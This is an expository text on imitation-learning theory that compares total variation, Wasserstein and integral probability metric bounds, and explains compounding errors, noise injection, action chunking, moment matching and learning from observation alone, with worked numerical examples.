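Suppose one robot controller always sends a motor the command 0.500 and another always sends 0.501. They never send the same command, so their TV is 1, and the bound allows a value gap as large as the whole range of the reward. Their squared Hellinger distance is 2 and their KL divergence is infinite, so bounds based on those measures don't help either. But if the reward changes by at most 1 for each unit of change in the command, the true gap is at most 0.001.

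An f-divergence depends only on the probabilities of outcomes, not on how close the outcomes are to each other. Rounding the commands to two decimal places would make these two policies identical, but 0.504 and 0.506 would still round to different values.

### Integral probability metrics

An integral probability metric (IPM) starts from a chosen class F of reward functions. It is the largest gap in expected reward that any function in the class can produce:

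d_F(P, Q) = the maximum over f in F of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]|.

If F contains every function with a range of at most 1, the IPM is TV. If F contains every function f for which f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than the distance between x and y, the IPM is the Wasserstein distance. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019) lists both as special cases, with TV scaled from 0 to 2.

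To bound the gap for a reward with a slope of at most L, draw X and Y from any coupling of P and Q. Then f(X) and f(Y) differ by at most L times the distance between X and Y, so

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| ≤ L × the average distance between X and Y.

The best coupling makes this average equal to the Wasserstein distance, W, so the gap is at most L × W. The same proof gives the TV bound if the distance between any two different outcomes is set to 1. For the two controllers, W is 0.001. If the reward also has a range of 1, the gap is at most the smaller of 1 and 0.001L, so the slope limit tightens the bound only if L is below 1,000.

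Wasserstein distance is also easier to estimate from samples. Suppose we draw two sets of 1,000 images from the same billion equally likely images. The sets have a 99.9% chance of sharing no images, in which case the TV between the two samples is 1. Sun and colleagues use this effect to prove that a learner comparing samples over all bounded functions may be unable to tell a perfect policy from a bad one.

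### How errors grow over an episode

A small difference in commands can become a large difference in position. Suppose the robot's position follows

next position = a × position + command,

where a is the amplification factor. If both controllers start from the same place and their commands always differ by e, the distance between them is e after one step, e + ae after two, and e(aᵗ − 1)/(a − 1) after t steps.

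Suppose the reward at each step is 1 minus the robot's distance from the first controller's path, or 0 if that distance is more than 1. The first controller then earns 50 over 50 steps. The table shows the second controller's results for e = 0.001.

| Amplification factor | Distance after 50 steps | Reward lost | TV bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.41 | 50 |
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 1.3 | 50 |
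| 1.1 | 1.16 | 12.1 | 50 |

With a factor of 0.9, the distance never exceeds 0.01, however long the episode. With a factor of 1.1, making e ten times smaller delays the same deviation by only about 24 steps.

The factor depends on the policy as well as the environment. If the environment multiplies deviations by 1.1 and the controller subtracts 0.3 times the current position from its command, the combined factor is 0.8. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, turn this into a general bound. Suppose the learner and the environment together shrink deviations by a factor ρ per step, up to a constant C, and the learner's action changes by at most K per unit of change in state. Then for rewards with a slope of at most 1,

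value gap ≤ C(2 + K)/(1 − ρ) × the total action error on the expert's states.

In the first row of the table, C = 1, K = 0 and ρ = 0.9, so the bound is 20 × 0.05 = 1, while the true loss is 0.41. This kind of stability may also explain why the walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments tolerated small errors.

### Adding noise to make TV informative again

If both controllers add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each command, their distributions overlap almost completely. The KL divergence per step is 0.001²/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.00005. Over 50 steps the total is 0.0025, so the trajectory TV is at most 0.035 and the value gap at most 1.8, whatever the amplification factor.

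But the noise also moves the robot. With a factor of 0.9, each controller loses about 8.7 of its 50 points to the noise, far more than the 0.41 that separated them before. With a factor of 1.1, the position after 50 steps has a standard deviation of about 26. Both controllers then perform very badly, and the TV bound guarantees only that their performance is similar.

*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* adds the noise to the policy's observation instead. The aim is total variation continuity, meaning that the policy's action distributions at two nearby observations have a small TV. A policy lacks this property if it passes a pillar on the left when it is left of the centre line and on the right otherwise, because two positions 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the line give a TV of 1.

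Suppose the policy instead acts on its position plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. By Pinsker's inequality, the distributions of the noisy positions from two points a distance u apart have a TV of at most u/(2σ). The policy sees only the noisy position, so by the data-processing inequality the TV between its action distributions is no larger. With σ = 0.02, the TV at the pillar falls from 1 to at most 0.025. This bound holds for any policy, however abruptly it switches.

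The imitation guarantee combines this property with low-level controllers. Each action is a short plan that includes feedback for keeping the robot near its intended path, so small deviations shrink while the plan runs. As long as the learner is within ε of the expert, continuity makes it choose the same plan as it would from the expert's exact position, except with a small probability γ(ε). The probability of being more than ε apart at any given time is therefore at most

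(number of plans) × γ(ε) + the summed probability of a plan that differs noticeably from the expert's,

where the last term uses the expert's states. With 10 plans, ε = 0.001 and σ = 0.02, the first term is 0.25. Errors add up over the plans but do not multiply.

A policy that reads its position with an error of about σ acts as though it were somewhere else, so σ must be smaller than the deviation ε that we can tolerate. But TV is small only when the policies' plans differ by much less than σ. The paper's theorem therefore requires the learner to match the expert's plans to within about ε², up to constants. For example, to stay within 0.01 of the expert, the learner must match the expert's plans to within about 0.0001.

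In a simulation of a small drone, a policy trained on one demonstration with feedback and large noise did better than one trained on ten demonstrations with neither, although the first policy's results varied widely between runs. When the policy produced raw motor commands without feedback, noise quickly made it worse.

### When copying continuous actions fails exponentially

The horizon-free results for cloning a deterministic expert assume that the learner can usually reproduce the expert's action exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that this is impossible for continuous actions, even in a one-step problem. From n noiseless examples of a function with a slope of at most 1, a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but its probability of matching the function's value exactly is still zero.

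Small errors can provably grow exponentially even in an environment that looks harmless, where the expert is smooth and deterministic and deviations die out both when the expert acts and when nobody does. In one family of such problems, a learner's error on the expert's states shrinks steadily with more demonstrations. But for at least one problem in the family, the learner's loss when it acts is that error times 1.05^H, up to constants and a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. This multiplier is about 11 for 50 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

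The proof uses two environments in which the robot's deviation has two components, only one of which appears in the relevant demonstrations. In one environment, the hidden component dies out only because the visible one counteracts it. The expert's actions cancel this interaction, so a learner that copies the expert cancels it too. With the paper's parameter set to ½, each step then multiplies the hidden component by 1.5 + k in one environment and by k − 0.875 in the other, where k is the learner's response to that component. The expert knows its environment and can choose k = −1.5 or k = 0.875, whichever makes the factor zero. The learner doesn't know which one it is in, and because the two factors always differ by 2.375, at least one has an absolute value of 1.1875 or more. In that environment, a small hidden deviation would grow about 5,400-fold in 50 steps if nothing limited it.

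Doing nothing would be safe in both environments but would not imitate the expert. In a simulation of this problem, training reduced the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations but increased its error when acting, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner doesn't know how the environment responds. If it did, it could consider only policies that keep the robot stable.
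- It learns only from the demonstrations, with no practice and no further questions to the expert. Offline reinforcement learning on the same data doesn't help.
- Its policy is smooth and depends only on the current state, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.
- The expert's states are not spread out enough to reveal the hidden component. If they have a sufficiently smooth and wide distribution, ordinary cloning avoids exponential growth.

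The third condition is unnecessary when the environment is unstable without control. For this case, Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems where, given enough state dimensions, the error of every method that learns only from demonstrations grows as 2^H.

### Executing several actions at once, and noisy demonstrations

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses one remedy for each of these two cases.

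In action chunking, the policy predicts several actions and the robot carries them out before the policy observes the state again. If the environment damps deviations by itself, they shrink during these steps, before the learner can react badly. Suppose the environment multiplies a deviation by 0.9 per step and the learner's reaction can make it five times larger. With 16 steps between reactions, the combined factor is 5 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.93, so deviations still shrink. Zhang and colleagues prove that with long enough chunks, the total squared deviation from the expert is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's data, and the constant does not depend on the horizon. The theorem assumes that the learned policy would be stable in the learner's implicit model of the environment, which need not be accurate.

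On a simulated task of hanging up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. The number of actions the robot executed before its next observation mattered much more than the number the policy predicted. The policy commanded positions, and a low-level controller tracked them, which made the system stable. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, action chunking severely hurt performance.

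For unstable environments, the demonstrations must change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, but record the action the expert intended. The data then show how the expert recovers from small deviations. The noise pushes the robot furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so these directions get the most data.

If half the demonstrations are clean and half noisy, the total squared deviation is at most of order H/σ² times the squared error on the combined data. This bound grows linearly in H instead of exponentially. The theorem requires smooth dynamics, noise below a certain size, and a smooth expert that can recover from small deviations. Training on noisy demonstrations alone can leave an error that more data barely reduces, because the noise shifts the robot away from the expert's normal path.

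On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger without querying the expert further. Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined the result.

### Moment matching

The average of a reward function under a policy is a moment of that policy. A learner that matches the expert on every moment in a class earns the same return as the expert for any reward in that class, even if it never takes the same actions. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy et al., 2021) shows that the loss from an imperfect match depends on which functions the learner matches and on whether it matches them in the expert's states or its own. In the table, ε is the average mismatch per step after rescaling all functions to a common range, and μ is the recoverability parameter, the largest loss in return that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. The bounds omit constant factors.

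| What the learner matches | What it needs besides demonstrations | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards along each policy's own trajectories | Practice in the environment | εH |
| The learner's own action values, in the expert's states | Nothing | εH² |
| The expert's action values, in the learner's states | Practice, and an expert to query | εμH |

The first row follows from adding up the difference in reward over H steps. The other two come from the performance difference lemma, averaged over either the expert's states or the learner's. The middle row has a second factor of H because an action value, the expected return from taking an action and then following a given policy, can be H times as large as a single reward.

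The three values of ε are not comparable, however. Suppose an expert earns 1 at each of 50 steps, while a learner steps off a cliff at the first step with probability 0.1 and earns nothing from then on. The expected loss is 5. The average reward mismatch is 0.1 per step, because it includes every step the learner spends at the bottom, and 0.1 × 50 = 5. In the expert's states, the mismatch appears only at the first step, so it averages 0.002 per step, and 0.002 × 50² is also 5.

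Making the reward mismatch small can also take a much longer search. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a tree in which every action leads to a new state. With 4 actions and 10 steps, a learner that matches rewards may have to search about a million trajectories, while one that matches action values in the expert's states has only 4 choices at each step.

### Learning from observations alone

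Sometimes the demonstrations contain no actions, as when a robot learns by watching a person. Behaviour cloning is then impossible, but the learner can still compare the states it reaches with the expert's. Sun and colleagues' algorithm learns a separate policy for each time step, in order, and fixes each one before learning the next. It chooses each policy to make the distribution of next observations as close as possible to the expert's, as measured by an integral probability metric (IPM).

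The loss is at most H²ε + H²b, where ε is the error from limited data and b depends on the class of functions. To carry a guarantee from one step to the next, the class needs to contain, for each of its functions, that function's average value one step later under the expert. The term b is the error in the best approximation the class contains, and more data doesn't reduce it. A richer class lowers b but needs more trajectories, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the size of the class.

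If the environment and the expert both change gradually with the state, b is zero for a class of functions with limited slope. But the number of trajectories then grows as 1/ε^(2+d), where d is the dimension of the observations. For ε = 0.1, this factor is 100,000 when d = 3 and a trillion when d = 10.

Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) prove in *MobILE* that learning from observations of an expert without its actions can take exponentially more samples than learning with them. Learning from observations can still be far easier than learning from rewards alone. In one family of problems built by Sun and colleagues, a single observed expert trajectory replaces a number of trials that grows as 2^H.

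### Choosing the class of rewards

All these guarantees assume that the class contains the relevant function. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues assume that it contains the true reward, and they suggest that a class for driving might include functions for staying near the centre of the lane and obeying the speed limit. A learner could match the expert on both and still never use its indicators. For methods that match the expert's action values, *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) likewise requires the class to contain the expert's true action-value function.

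The reward's slope has no limit if the reward jumps at a threshold. If a fuse blows whenever the motor command exceeds 0.5005, and the reward is 1 with the fuse intact and 0 otherwise, the two controllers' rewards differ by 1. The TV bound equals this gap, while the Wasserstein bound for a slope of 1 is wrongly 0.001. Hitting a wall or dropping an object can create similar thresholds.

If the reward changes gradually except for a jump at one known threshold, we can use a bound between the TV and Wasserstein bounds. It is L × W plus the size of the jump times the probability that the two coupled outcomes fall on opposite sides of the threshold. For the two fixed commands that probability is 1, so the bound is no better than TV. If the commands vary from step to step with a standard deviation of 0.1 and always differ by 0.001, the probability is at most 0.4%.
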